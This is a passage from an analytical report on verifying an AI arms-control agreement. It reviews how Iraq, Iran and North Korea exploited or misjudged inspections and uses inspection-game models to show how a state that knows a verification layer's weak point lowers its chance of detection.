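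Knowing the inspectors' movements did not protect Iraq against evidence held abroad. UNSCOM learned from Western suppliers that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of growth media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria, in 1988. Iraq could account for only 22 tons. Iraqi officials said the other 17 tons had gone to hospital clinics that had all burned down in riots. But Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so 17 tons would have lasted them at least 85 years, and the growth media had come in drums far larger than the packages hospitals buy. Tucker thinks that earlier success at deceiving the UN had made the Iraqi authorities careless. Iraq later admitted producing thousands of litres of anthrax spores and botulinum toxin at its al-Hakam plant, which UNSCOM blew up in 1996.

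Iran obtained more direct evidence of what inspectors were thinking. According to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025), the IAEA's 31 May report to member states on Iran's undeclared nuclear work said the Agency had found conclusive evidence that Iran had acquired its highly confidential documents, including questions that inspectors intended to ask at upcoming inspections. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, repeated the charge on 9 June, saying that Iran had collected and analysed the documents and that the episode went back several years (Shafaq News, *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust*, 2025). The Agency's report does not explain how Iran got the documents.

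Iran rejected the whole report as politically motivated. Neither Albright and colleagues nor Shafaq News reports a specific Iranian response to the charge about the documents. Israel's prime minister, Naftali Bennett, had made a similar accusation in 2022, when he published papers that he said showed Iran stealing Agency documents and using them to evade investigation. The papers came from an archive that Israeli agents had taken from Tehran and that Iran dismisses as fabricated. It is unclear whether Bennett's papers and Grossi's charge concern the same documents.

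An inspected state can learn from what the inspectors' list of questions leaves out as well as from what it contains. In the earlier example of the flawed network taps, the state would take the risk only if it was at least 79 percent sure that the inspectors had missed the flaw. It could reach that level only slowly by observing inspectors or running small trials. It could reach it at once by reading an internal paper that listed everything the inspectors wanted to ask and didn't mention the flaw, though the inspectors might have kept their most sensitive suspicions out of the paper.

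What Iran did with the questions is less well documented than the theft. Albright and colleagues describe false explanations and the clearing of several sites, but do not connect either to the documents. Knowing where inspectors will look helps a state only to the extent that it can remove what they are able to detect, and Iran did not always manage this. It emptied and cleaned a small uranium-processing plant at Varamin in 2004, but when inspectors gained access in 2020 they still found particles of man-made uranium. They also found such particles at two other cleaned sites. At a fourth, Lavisan-Shian, the clean-up in 2003 and 2004 was so thorough that sampling was impossible.

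On 12 June 2025 the Agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. After that, no one could tell how much the leak would have weakened ordinary inspections.

### Technical limits

The clearest example of a state exploiting a technical limit also comes from Iraq. It involves foreign intelligence, the part of verification that an inspected state usually knows least about.

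During the Iran-Iraq war in the 1980s, the United States supplied Iraq with satellite images, and Iraqi officials learned from them how much the satellites could see and how analysts read the pictures. Iraq then built its nuclear plants to look unimportant from above. It also chose electromagnetic separation, an enrichment method from the 1940s that few American photo-interpreters would recognise.

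Iraq's concealment worked for years. US analysts saw large disc-shaped objects in their images and could not explain them until a human source helped the inspectors identify them as the magnets of enrichment machines. The satellites had recorded the discs perfectly well, but Iraq had learned the habits of the people who interpreted the images. Some of its success was luck. In the PNNL conversations, an official recalls that Iraq's purchases for centrifuge enrichment, a different method, had left "lots of footprints" by the late 1980s, and that nobody pushed the Agency to follow them up.

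According to the same conversations, the IAEA decided around 1980 that its surveillance cameras in Pakistan were inadequate, and Pakistan reluctantly accepted more cameras to avoid further trouble with the Agency. The inspectors identified this gap themselves, and it is unclear from the account whether Pakistan had noticed it earlier or exploited it.

### Two misjudgements

In 1992, North Korea let IAEA inspectors in for the first time under its treaty obligations. It declared that it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Its officials knew their plant and what they had done there, and they could reasonably expect inspectors to focus on measuring declared material, as the IAEA had done elsewhere for years.

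The inspectors also wiped surfaces in the plant and sent the samples to laboratories abroad. Plutonium contains the isotope plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the separation took place. After *t* years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is about 2^(*t*/14.3) − 1, which gives 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. The samples contained plutonium of several ages, which pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, every particle would have had the same age.

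The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that North Korea probably had undeclared plutonium. US satellite images also showed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared nuclear waste. When the Agency demanded access to the sites in February 1993, North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors never established how much plutonium North Korea had separated.

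There is no reliable North Korean account of what its officials expected. They probably underestimated what a laboratory could learn from samples, since they let inspectors take some that contradicted their declaration. The method was new to the Agency, which had just begun to use it in Iraq. North Korea seems to have understood the inspections of the 1980s well and planned for those.

Iraq had made a similar mistake a year earlier. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) that Saddam expected the new inspectors to make a few visits, much as the IAEA had before the war, and then certify that Iraq had no banned weapons. Duelfer considers this assumption reasonable, and other governments had similar expectations. The Washington Institute's *From UNSCOM to UNMOVIC* (2000) says the inspectors' "rigor and efficiency" took Saddam and his advisers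 by surprise.

In Thorne's account, the first team arrived in May 1991 and found wrecked buildings stripped of equipment. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed a far larger electricity supply than such a factory would need. American experts who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb project then recognised an enrichment plant in the team's photographs. Immediately after the team left the country, Iraqi crews dug up the disc-shaped magnets they had buried outside Tuwaitha, and reconnaissance photographs recorded them doing it.

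The second team went to the military camp where Iraq had taken the magnets. Guards refused it entry, and by the time the Iraqis let the inspectors in three days later, the magnets were gone. Three days after that, the team appeared without warning at another camp. While officials argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving through a rear exit, and two others chased it by car. They photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment, some of it uncovered. On 7 July, nine days after the chase, Iraq declared that it had worked on three methods of enriching uranium.

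Iraq had timed its work correctly around the inspectors' visit, but when it dug up the magnets afterward, satellites could still detect them. Iraq had also been moving incriminating documents from place to place to keep them from inspectors, and in September a human source revealed where some of them were. The inspectors reached the building in time and found a progress report on the design of a nuclear weapon. In both cases, a precaution against one layer of verification gave another layer a chance to detect what Iraq was hiding.

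Saddam's misjudgement may have continued after 1991. Pincus (2012) reported that a declassified CIA review of the agency's errors over Iraq also showed how Saddam had "misjudged the capability of international inspectors". But evidence about his thinking comes largely from officials interviewed after his fall, and the Iraq Survey Group warned that many of them feared prosecution and blamed people who could not contradict them.

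### What the record supports

Past cases best support the claim that inspected states exploit what they know about procedure and timing. Inspectors and Iraqi officials agree on what happened at Tuwaitha, the concealment lasted about a decade, and how the knowledge helped is clear. Volkswagen also exploited its knowledge of a test procedure, and later confessed. Procedures are also the easiest to learn about, because inspectors repeat them and often publish them.

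There is good evidence that Iraq and Iran discovered some of the inspectors' suspicions, but much less evidence of what they gained from this. Iraq certainly cleared sites before inspections, but nobody knows how many of the fruitless visits resulted from that. Iran had the inspectors' questions, but the public evidence does not show that it changed any particular answer because of them. The evidence that states exploited technical flaws is weaker still, since Iraq's knowledge of satellites was mostly about how people used them.

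These judgements rest only on episodes that came to light, often for reasons unrelated to the weakness the state had exploited. The world learned about Tuwaitha because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost a war. Otherwise, Iraq's nuclear programme would probably have stayed hidden for longer, and this section might lack its most important case. A defector identified the interpreter. Volkswagen's software might have gone undiscovered for years longer if a non-profit group had not paid for a road test.

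Historians mostly see the cases that came to light, which can distort a comparison between the kinds of knowledge. If states exploited a known timetable ten times and a secret hardware flaw ten times, but five of the timetable cases and only one of the hardware cases came to light, historians might conclude that hardware flaws hardly matter. Misjudgements are probably overrepresented too, because a state that misjudges a layer of verification is more likely to be caught. States that studied the inspectors, found no opening and decided not to cheat leave little trace in the record.

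Observers can also see concealment where there is none. In February 2003 US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented an intercepted order to remove references to nerve agents as proof that Iraq was obstructing inspections. A later Pentagon study found that he and the intelligence agencies had misread the order, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*. Saddam's earlier behaviour had made concealment seem the obvious explanation.

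Past inspections offer the least evidence about the chips, network taps and sensors on which much of the proposed verification of an AI agreement depends. No state in these cases is known to have defeated an inspector's device through a hidden defect. This is only weak reassurance, because the inspectors relied on few such devices and a state that had secretly defeated one would be among the least likely to appear in the record.

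## Inspection games when only one side knows the weak point

Past cases show that states used what they knew about inspections, but not how much that knowledge was worth. Game theory can measure its value, though only with some drastic simplification. An inspection game is a mathematical model with two players, an inspector who cannot check everything and an inspected party that has promised to follow a rule but might gain by breaking it. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) traces the first serious work on these games to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of arms control inspections. By the time Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir surveyed the field in *Inspection Games* (1995), it had spread to many other activities that require inspection.

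The basic model assumes that both players know how good the inspections are. This assumption fails when the inspected state has found a weak point that the inspector doesn't know about.

### The deterrence threshold

Suppose a state gets 0 if it complies, gains *b* if it cheats undetected, and loses *c* if the inspector catches it. If cheating is detected with probability *p*, it brings the state (1 − *p*)*b* − *pc* on average. Inspections deter the state when this is zero or less, which happens when *p* is at least *b*/(*b* + *c*). For *b* = 1 and *c* = 2, the threshold is one-third, so the state cheats at a detection probability of 30 percent, where cheating is worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and complies at 40 percent, where it is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. At exactly one-third, cheating and complying are worth the same, and modellers usually assume that the state complies. The state in the earlier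 example, which would accept a risk of at most 25 percent, stands to lose three times as much as it could gain.

Only the ratio of loss to gain matters, but Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) write in *Inspection Games over Time* that analysts can often estimate these gains and losses only very roughly or not at all. The ratio also differs between states, so a detection probability that deters one may not deter another. Avenhaus and Krieger recall that IAEA administrators nevertheless wanted a single figure for states with different incentives. The American statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they were looking for "a technical solution of a political problem".

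False alarms raise the detection probability needed to deter a violation. If the inspector wrongly accuses an honest state with probability α, and each accusation lowers the state's payoff by *f*, the expected payoff from complying is −*f*α instead of 0. The threshold then becomes (*b* + *f*α)/(*b* + *c*). With *f* = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the threshold in the example rises from 33 to 35 percent.

False alarms also weaken the inspector's reasons for inspecting. If she were sure that the state complied, her inspections could produce only false alarms, and she would rather stop. But if she stopped, the state would cheat. When both sides choose at the same time, the game has only one Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone. In that equilibrium, each side acts at random and the state sometimes cheats.

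The inspector can avoid this outcome by committing herself first, which game theorists call inspector leadership. In the version of the game that Maschler (1966) analysed in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, she may announce in advance the probabilities with which she will inspect, without revealing the date or place of an inspection. The state has already promised to comply, so it cannot openly threaten to cheat. Avenhaus shows that, with false alarms in the model, the inspector does best to announce a procedure just strict enough to make the state indifferent between complying and cheating, and that the state then complies. Avenhaus and Okada (1992) report in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* that various international safeguards systems use the principle.

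Even when inspectors check about as often as a model recommends, the results can differ from its predictions if the inspected party knows more than the model assumes. Avenhaus analysed ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the model recommends checking just often enough that the expected fine per trip without a ticket equals the fare. The fines should then cover the cost of the checks. Munich's rate of checks was close to the recommended one, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. One reason, according to Avenhaus, was that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before the checks began. Those passengers were therefore less likely to be caught than the model assumed.

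### Types and hidden facts

The economist John Harsanyi introduced the standard way to model private information. Each player has a type, which represents what it knows and its opponent does not. The state's type might be "route A is weak" or "route B is weak". The state knows which it is, while the inspector has only a probability for each. A strategy specifies what each type would do, and in equilibrium each type does as well as it can given its beliefs about the other player.

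The calculation usually requires both players to start from the same probabilities and to know that they do. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, consider this unrealistic between adversaries, who have reason to hide their beliefs. Their method advises only one side. The analyst assigns probabilities to the opponent's aims and beliefs, then works out what the opponent would do in each case to get a forecast. The opponent is forecasting too, so the analyst also has to model the opponent's forecast, and continues this way until there is no information to support another step. An inspector who used this method wouldn't have to assume that the other government shares her opinion of a network tap, but she would have to guess that government's opinion.

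How much private information matters depends on what is hidden. In many models the inspector does not know whether a violation has already happened. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) describes an inspector who has fewer inspections than there are periods. The inspected party sees every visit, but the inspector learns of a violation only if she inspects while it is taking place. Suppose there are three periods and one inspection, and a violator loses as much when caught as it gains when it escapes. The inspector should then inspect in the first period with probability one-quarter. If she hasn't, she should inspect in the second period with probability one-third, and otherwise in the third. The same probabilities are best whether the state intends one violation or two, and whether or not it has already got away with one, so the inspector would do no better if she knew. This result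 depends on how von Stengel sets the payoffs, and he shows that it does not hold if they are made more general.

Avenhaus and Krieger found that watching the inspector can help an operator. They compared two operators of a nuclear facility over a year with two inspections at three possible dates. One operator had to fix its plan at the start, and the other could wait to see whether an inspector came. If inspections never miss a violation, waiting brings no advantage, and detection takes four months on average in both cases. If each inspection has a chance between zero and one-half of missing a violation, the operator that waits delays detection for longer. Avenhaus and Krieger suggest that this is because, after an inspection that finds nothing, the operator knows whether there was anything to find and the inspector does not. They admit that this does not explain why the advantage disappears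 when the chance of a miss is above one-half.

In other models, the hidden facts concern the players themselves. Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir extended inspector leadership to games with incomplete information in 1991. In *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*, McCann and Dahan give both sides private information. A smuggler hides goods of different value in several places, such as ports, and an inspector sends out teams with different detection rates. The smuggler is unsure of those rates, and the inspector is unsure what the smuggler is carrying.

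McCann and Dahan found that the inspector gains nothing by keeping the quality of her teams secret. For example, if one team finds 80 percent of hidden goods and another finds 20 percent, and the inspector tosses a coin to decide which of two similar ports each team visits, goods in either port face a 50 percent chance of detection. A smuggler who knows how good each team is still doesn't know where the better one will be. The inspector did benefit from information about the smuggler. In a simulation of Californian ports, which combined real trade and seizure data with assumed figures, removing her uncertainty about the cargo raised the value of the drugs she found by about $20 million a year. The first small reduction in uncertainty produced hardly any of this gain.

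A layer in an AI agreement is harder to move than a team with a dog. If the weakness is in a data centre's chips, or in the power sensors the inspector uses to find undeclared work, it stays on that route, and a state that knows about it knows which route to take. McCann and Dahan describe a 2024 game by Bahamondes and Dahan in which each place has its own detection probability, as each route does here, but in that game both players know all the probabilities. In Heyes's *Endogenous Inspectability* (1994), a firm can spend money to make itself harder to inspect.

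No published game seems to assume that each route has a fixed quality known only to the inspected state. One may exist in a thesis or technical report, since Avenhaus and Krieger complain that many inspection models have appeared only in such sources, which are hard to obtain. A small example is enough to show the effect.

### Two routes and one check

Suppose a state could break an AI agreement by misreporting a declared training run (route A) or by doing undeclared work in a known data centre (route B). The inspector has the resources to check only one route. Her check would detect a violation with probability 0.8 on one route and 0.2 on the other, and each route is equally likely to be the weak one, where the probability is 0.2. Assume for now that the state will cheat on one route and wants to avoid detection, while the inspector wants to detect the violation.

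If neither side knows which route is weak, each chooses a route at random. Half the time, the inspector checks the route the state has taken. When she does, her check works with an average probability of (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5, so the overall chance of detection is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

If only the state knows which route is weak, it takes that route. The inspector still checks it half the time, but her check there works with probability 0.2, so the chance of detection falls to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

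If only the inspector knows the weak point, she always checks the strong route. The state chooses at random and takes that route half the time, so the probability of detection is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.

If both sides know which route is weak, both have to be unpredictable. An inspector who always checked the strong route would never catch a state that took the weak one. If she checks the strong route with probability *q*, the state's chance of being caught is 0.8*q* on that route and 0.2(1 − *q*) on the weak one, and it will take the route where that chance is lower. The inspector does best by making the two equal, at *q* = 0.2, which gives a 0.16 chance of detection on either route. She spends four-fifths of her checks on the weak route, where they work worst, because the state is tempted to go there. By the same reasoning, the state takes the weak route four-fifths of the time.

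The last column of the table gives the smallest loss that would deter a state with a gain of 1, calculated with the threshold formula.

| Who knows which route is weak | Inspector checks | State takes | Chance of detection | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | Either, at random | Either, at random | 0.25 | 3 |
| Only the state | Either, at random | The weak route | 0.10 | 9 |
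| Only the inspector | The strong route | Either, at random | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Both sides | The weak route 80% of the time | The weak route 80% of the time | 0.16 | 5.25 |

If the state gains 1 from cheating undetected and loses 2 when caught, the detection probability needed to deter it is one-third. The equipment is the same whether both sides, neither side or only one side knows the weak route, but inspections reach this threshold only when the inspector alone knows. When only the state knows, the penalty needed to deter it is three times as large as when neither side knows.

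The inspector is also worse off when both sides know the weak point than when neither does. If only the state knows it, the chance of detection falls from 25 to 10 percent. If the inspector then finds it too, the chance rises only to 16 percent, because she can direct her checks better but the state still avoids the route where they work well. To get back to 25 percent or more, she would have to improve the weak check itself.

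### Why the ignorant inspector cannot do better

An inspector who suspects that the state knows the weak route might try to compensate by changing how she divides her checks. Let *x* be the probability that she checks route A. If A is the weak route, the state takes A and faces a risk of 0.2*x*. If B is weak, the state takes B and faces a risk of 0.2(1 − *x*). Since the two possibilities are equally likely, the average is

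0.5 × 0.2*x* + 0.5 × 0.2(1 − *x*) = 0.10,

whatever *x* is. Every check that she moves from B to A helps her if A is weak and hurts her equally if B is. She can work out the state's whole strategy, which is to take the weak route, but she lacks the one fact that would let her use it.

A very uneven split of inspections lowers the average chance of catching the state. Suppose the inspector checks A nine times out of ten. If A is weak, the state's risk of being caught is 18 percent at A and 8 percent at B, so it switches to B. If B is weak, its risk there is 2 percent. The average falls to 5 percent. When the probability *x* of checking A is between 0.2 and 0.8, the state always prefers the weak route and the average stays at 10 percent.

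Dividing checks unevenly can still deter some violations. Suppose a state would lose 6 if caught and gain 1 otherwise, so it complies when the risk of being caught is above one-seventh, or about 14 percent. If the inspector divides her checks evenly between routes A and B, the risk is 10 percent whichever route is weak, and the state cheats. If she announces that she will check A 80 percent of the time, the risk is 16 percent when A is weak, and the state complies. When B is weak, the risk is 4 percent, and the state cheats. The average risk over the two possibilities is 10 percent under both plans, but the uneven plan prevents half the violations and catches only 4 percent of the rest. Inspectors who care mostly about prevention might accept this, but the choice would be harder for a government that feared one large undetected violation.

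Leadership also works less well when the inspector's advantage is knowledge the state lacks. An inspector who alone knows the weak route reaches 40 percent only if the state can't tell where she will check. If she had to announce the odds of checking each route, any tilt would hint at which one is strong. She would then do best to announce even odds, which brings her back to 25 percent. She could safely announce a rule such as "we check where our checks work best" if the state could not work out where that was.

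### How much the example depends on its assumptions

The example assumes the state has perfect knowledge, which a real state would rarely have. Suppose instead that its engineers identify the weak route correctly with probability *s*, and that the state follows their advice. Its risk is then 0.5 × [0.2*s* + 0.8(1 − *s*)], or 0.4 − 0.3*s*. At *s* = 0.5 the advice is no better than a guess, and the risk is 25 percent. At *s* = 0.75 the risk is 17.5 percent, so engineers who are right three times out of four give the state half the benefit of certainty. A state that mistakes the strong route for the weak one and is sure of it faces a 40 percent risk, which is worse than if it had guessed. North Korea may have been in this position in 1992, when it let inspectors take samples that contradicted its declaration.

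The state may also be wrong about what the inspector knows. If it believes that it alone has found the flaw, it will always take the weak route. An inspector who knows about both the flaw and the state's belief will then check that route every time and catch the state with a probability of 20 percent. That is twice the 10 percent the state expected, and higher than the 16 percent it would face if it knew that both sides were informed.

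The state should take the weak route unless it expects the inspector to check there more than 80 percent of the time, so it does not need to know much about her plans. This answers part of the objection that Rios and Rios Insua raise. Two governments could disagree considerably about the odds of a check there, and the state would still behave as the example assumes.

The gap between the routes matters a great deal. If the checks worked with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the average would still be 0.5, and the chance of detection would still be 25 percent if neither side knew the weak point. It would be 20 percent, instead of 10, if only the state knew, 30 percent if only the inspector knew, and 24 percent if both did. An agreement whose layers are all mediocre loses less to an informed cheater than one of the same average quality that combines excellent layers with poor ones.

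The example also leaves out repeated inspections. An inspector who returned every year might learn from what she found, and catching the state on route B would give her some evidence about where it thought the weak point was. But with a 10 percent chance of detecting each violation, she would catch the first one, on average, at the tenth violation.

### Treaty preferences as a signal

States negotiate over verification before inspections begin, and their preferences might reveal what they know. A state that planned to cheat and knew of a flaw in the on-chip layer would welcome an agreement that relied on that layer. Inspectors might hope to find the weak point by noting which layers a state favours and which it resists.

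Law-abiding states also have reasons to resist some layers of verification. A government may not want foreigners to learn how its companies train their models or what its military runs on its chips, and the layers that reveal the most about a possible violation often reveal the most about other activities too. Commercial inspections raise the same difficulty. Heyes notes that US firms have a constitutional right to privacy, so environmental inspectors must begin with remote sensing from outside the perimeter fence. If a clean factory has trade secrets to protect, it has as much reason as a polluting one to keep inspectors out.

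Honest states are also likely to be in the majority. The book chapter *Inspector Leadership* observes that inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases. Inspectors would therefore mostly encounter the preferences of states with no plan to cheat.

A state's preference for one verification layer may reveal little about which layer is weak, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agreement can rely on either analog sensors or on-chip records, and that one of the two is weak, with equal probability. Ninety percent of states are honest, and nine in ten of these ask for the sensors because they are less intrusive. The other 10 percent plan to cheat and ask for whichever layer they know to be weak. If the sensors are weak, a state asks for them with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.91. If the sensors are strong, it does so with probability 0.81. After a state asks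 for the sensors, the inspector's probability that they are weak should therefore rise only from 50 percent to 0.91/(0.91 + 0.81), or about 53 percent.

The inspector learns more from an unusual request. A state asks for the on-chip layer with probability 0.19 if that layer is weak and 0.09 if it is strong, so the request raises the probability that the layer is weak from 50 to about 68 percent. But a state that planned to exploit an on-chip flaw could foresee this inference. It could accept the on-chip layer while pretending to be reluctant, or complain about its secrets as other states do and wait for the other side to insist. The inspector would then hear the same thing from a cheating state as from an honest one.

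Reciprocity makes a government's preferences even harder to interpret. An agreement between the United States and China would probably put similar verification layers in both countries, so a government that argued for a weak layer at home would also let its rival exploit the same weakness. A government that knew about the flaw and wanted the agreement to work would have good reason to oppose that layer. But its opposition might look just like an attempt to avoid inspection, especially if it did not want to explain how it found the flaw.

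Negotiators could learn more by removing the honest reason for an objection and seeing whether the objection remains. Suppose that states planning to cheat refuse a strong but intrusive layer 90 percent of the time, and honest states refuse it 70 percent of the time to protect their secrets. If one state in ten plans to cheat, a refusal raises the probability that a state is planning to cheat from 10 percent to only 12.5 percent. Now suppose the inspector offers a version that reports only whether the state passed, and 10 percent of honest states still refuse, while cheaters refuse as often as before. A refusal would then raise the probability to 50 percent. This works only if honest states believe that the new version protects their secrets, and a government that distrusts the inspector's chips may keep refusing even if it has no plan to cheat.

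## Where a cheater who knows the weak layer puts its effort

In the two-route example, the inspector could check only one route at a time, and the state only had to choose where to cheat. In a real regime, most layers would operate continuously, and the state could also put evasion effort (money, time, skill and secrecy) into lowering its chance of detection. How much the state gains from knowing the weakest layer depends on how the layers are arranged.

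### Three arrangements of the same layers

Suppose a regime has three layers, each with a 0.6 chance of detecting a violation on any route it covers, and one of them has a flaw. The state has one unit of evasion effort, which cuts a layer's detection probability to 0.06 if the layer is flawed but only to 0.54 if it is sound. An informed state knows which layer has the flaw, while a guessing state picks at random and hits the flawed layer one time in three. The numbers are invented, but the comparison between arrangements does not depend much on them.

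When three redundant layers cover the same route and fail independently, the state escapes only if all three miss the violation. If it makes no effort to evade them, it escapes with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so the chance of detection is 0.94. An informed state targets the weak layer and escapes with probability 0.94 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.15, which lowers the chance of detection to 0.85. A state that wrongly targets a sound layer escapes with probability 0.46 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.07, so its chance of detection is 0.93. A state that guesses therefore faces an average chance of detection of 1/3 × 0.85 + 2/3 × 0.93 = 0.90.

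Now suppose each layer guards a different route, and the state takes one route and spends its unit of effort on the layer there. If it knows which layer is weak, the chance of detection is 0.06. If it guesses, the chance is 1/3 × 0.06 + 2/3 × 0.54 = 0.38.

Knowing where the flaw is makes the state about one and a half times as likely to escape in both arrangements. Its chance of escape rises from 10 to 15 percent with redundant layers, and from 62 to 94 percent when each layer guards a separate route. The state in the earlier example, which would lose twice as much if caught as it could gain, complies if the chance of detection is at least one-third. It would therefore comply with redundant layers even if it knew where the flaw was, but with separate routes it would comply only if it had to guess. The inspector cannot always choose the safer arrangement, because putting all three layers on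 one route leaves the others unwatched.

In the third arrangement, the layers are redundant but share a dependency, such as a component from the same supplier, and the flaw is in that component. With one unit of effort, the state can exploit the flaw in all three layers and cut each layer's chance of detection to 0.06. It then escapes with probability 0.94³ = 0.83, so the inspector's chance of detecting it is 0.17, although on paper it is still 0.94. Even an inspector who assumed that the state had found a flaw in one of the layers would expect 0.85.

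| Arrangement | No evasion effort | One unit, state guesses | One unit, state knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant layers, one flawed | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| One layer per route, one flawed | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Redundant layers, same flaw in all | 0.94 | 0.85, if it exploits the flaw in only one layer | 0.17 |

In the last row, the state gains fairly little from knowing that one layer has a flaw, and much more from knowing that the other layers contain the same component.

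### More effort than one layer can absorb

Suppose the state can put three units of effort into defeating three redundant layers and knows which one is flawed. If it puts all its effort into the flawed layer, that layer's detection probability falls by a factor of ten with each unit, from 0.6 to 0.0006. Each sound layer still misses the cheating with probability 0.4, so the state escapes with probability 0.9994 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and is detected with probability 0.84. If it puts one unit into each layer instead, the flawed layer misses the cheating with probability 0.94 and each sound layer with probability 0.46. The state then escapes with probability 0.94 × 0.46 × 0.46 = 0.20 and is detected with probability 0.80.

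Spreading the effort works better than spending it all on the flawed layer, because the first unit spent there brings most of the possible gain. It raises the state's chance of getting past that layer from 0.40 to 0.94, which multiplies its overall chance of escape by 2.35. A second unit there raises 0.94 to 0.994, a factor of only 1.06, while the same unit spent on a sound layer raises 0.40 to 0.46, a factor of 1.15. Effort on the flawed layer alone cannot bring the chance of detection below 0.84, because the other two layers still apply.

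The common claim that cheaters attack the weakest layer is therefore true of the first unit of effort but not the next two. When each layer guards a separate route, the claim is true of every unit, because a state gains nothing by weakening a layer on a route it does not use. An inspector who finds signs of tampering with one of several redundant layers cannot conclude that it is the weakest, because the state might already have tampered with the weakest one.

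In economics, Kovenock and Roberson (2017) reached a similar result in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, which models a conflict between an attacker and a defender who divide their forces among networks of targets, such as the parts of a power grid. The defender must hold every target in a weakest-link network but only one in a best-shot network, and the attacker wins the whole conflict by defeating a single network. In every equilibrium, the attacker attacks at most one network, sending forces to just one target if it is a weakest-link network and to every target if it is a best-shot network. A set of redundant layers resembles a best-shot network, because the inspector succeeds if any one layer works, and a regime with several routes resembles a collection of such networks. By this analogy, a cheater would choose one route and work on all the layers that guard it.

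The result depends on the rule for who wins a target. Kovenock and Roberson assume that the side with more force there always wins. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, also studied a defender who must hold every target, but they allowed for chance, so that a side's probability of winning a target equals its share of the total effort spent there. In their model, the attacker attacks every target, and the defender is at such a disadvantage that it sometimes gives up without a fight. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta tested both rules in a laboratory experiment in 2010. When the larger force always won, attackers chose a single target more than 80 percent of the time, as the theory predicts. When chance played a part, they still chose a single target almost 45 percent of the time, and attacked every target less than 30 percent of the time.

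Neither model includes a player who privately knows of a flaw. Both also treat a failed attack only as wasted effort. A state that fails to evade one layer exposes its violation, so it has more reason than the attackers in these models to keep to a single route.

The people who help a state get round a technical layer could also report the evasion, a risk the toy model has ignored so far. Suppose each unit of effort carries an independent risk of exposing the whole scheme. A unit spent on a sound layer multiplies the state's chance of escape by 1.15, so it is worthwhile only if the risk is below 13 percent (1 − 1/1.15). The first unit spent on the flawed layer multiplies that chance by 2.35, so it is worthwhile at any risk up to 57 percent (1 − 1/2.35). If the risk lies between these figures, the state does best to attack only the flawed layer. The common claim may therefore be right more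 often than the first calculation suggests, but the reason is the danger of involving more people.

### Costs that push a cheater off the weak route

Baker and colleagues mention two exceptions to the weak-link rule. One is that a state might accept a greater risk elsewhere for practical reasons, such as the high cost of a violation on the least-watched route.

Suppose again that each route has one layer, and that the least-watched route is also the most expensive, perhaps because the state would have to build a hidden data centre. The extra cost is 0.9, on a scale where the gain from undetected cheating is 1. If the state loses 2 when caught, the weak route is worth 0.94 − 0.06 × 2 − 0.9 = −0.08 and a sound route is worth 0.46 − 0.54 × 2 = −0.62, so the state complies. If it loses only 0.5 when caught, the weak route is worth 0.94 − 0.03 − 0.9 = 0.01 and a sound route is worth 0.46 − 0.27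 = 0.19, so the state takes a sound route and accepts a 54 percent chance of detection. A high cost on the weak route moves a cheater to a better-watched route only if that route was already worth more than complying. Otherwise it deters cheating, and the inspector benefits in both cases.

Checks that a determined state could defeat still have some value. Baker and colleagues regard satellite images as only a supplement, because a state could disguise a data centre or build it underground. But doing so would probably cost more and need more accomplices than building one in the open.

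Routes may also differ in how much success is worth to the cheater. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, models defence against terrorism with an attacker who sees the defences and a defender who doesn't know how much the attacker values each target. The attacker multiplies each target's value by the chance that an attack on it would succeed, and chooses the target with the highest result. By this rule, an informed state in the toy model would leave the flawed route for a sound one if success on the sound route were worth a little over twice as much (0.94/0.46). A hidden data centre that a state could use for years might well be worth that much more to it than a single misreported training run.

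In Bier's model, protecting one target makes an attack on the others more likely, so a defender can make a minor target too secure. In an AI agreement, very strict checks on missing approvals might lead a state to hide its work altogether. This matters only if the routes to cheating lead to violations of different severity, because an inspector has no reason to prefer one route over another if they all lead to the same forbidden model.

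Some security researchers doubt weakest-link reasoning altogether because of the practical costs of attacks. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) notes that most internet users come to no harm each year, although almost all of them have some weak point. It argues that this is because criminals attack people in large numbers and need a profit on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than they are worth. The argument only partly applies to arms control. A state planning a violation also has to weigh costs, but it faces one inspection regime and can spend years studying it, so weak points that a criminal would find too expensive to look for may be well within its reach.

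### Splitting a violation between routes

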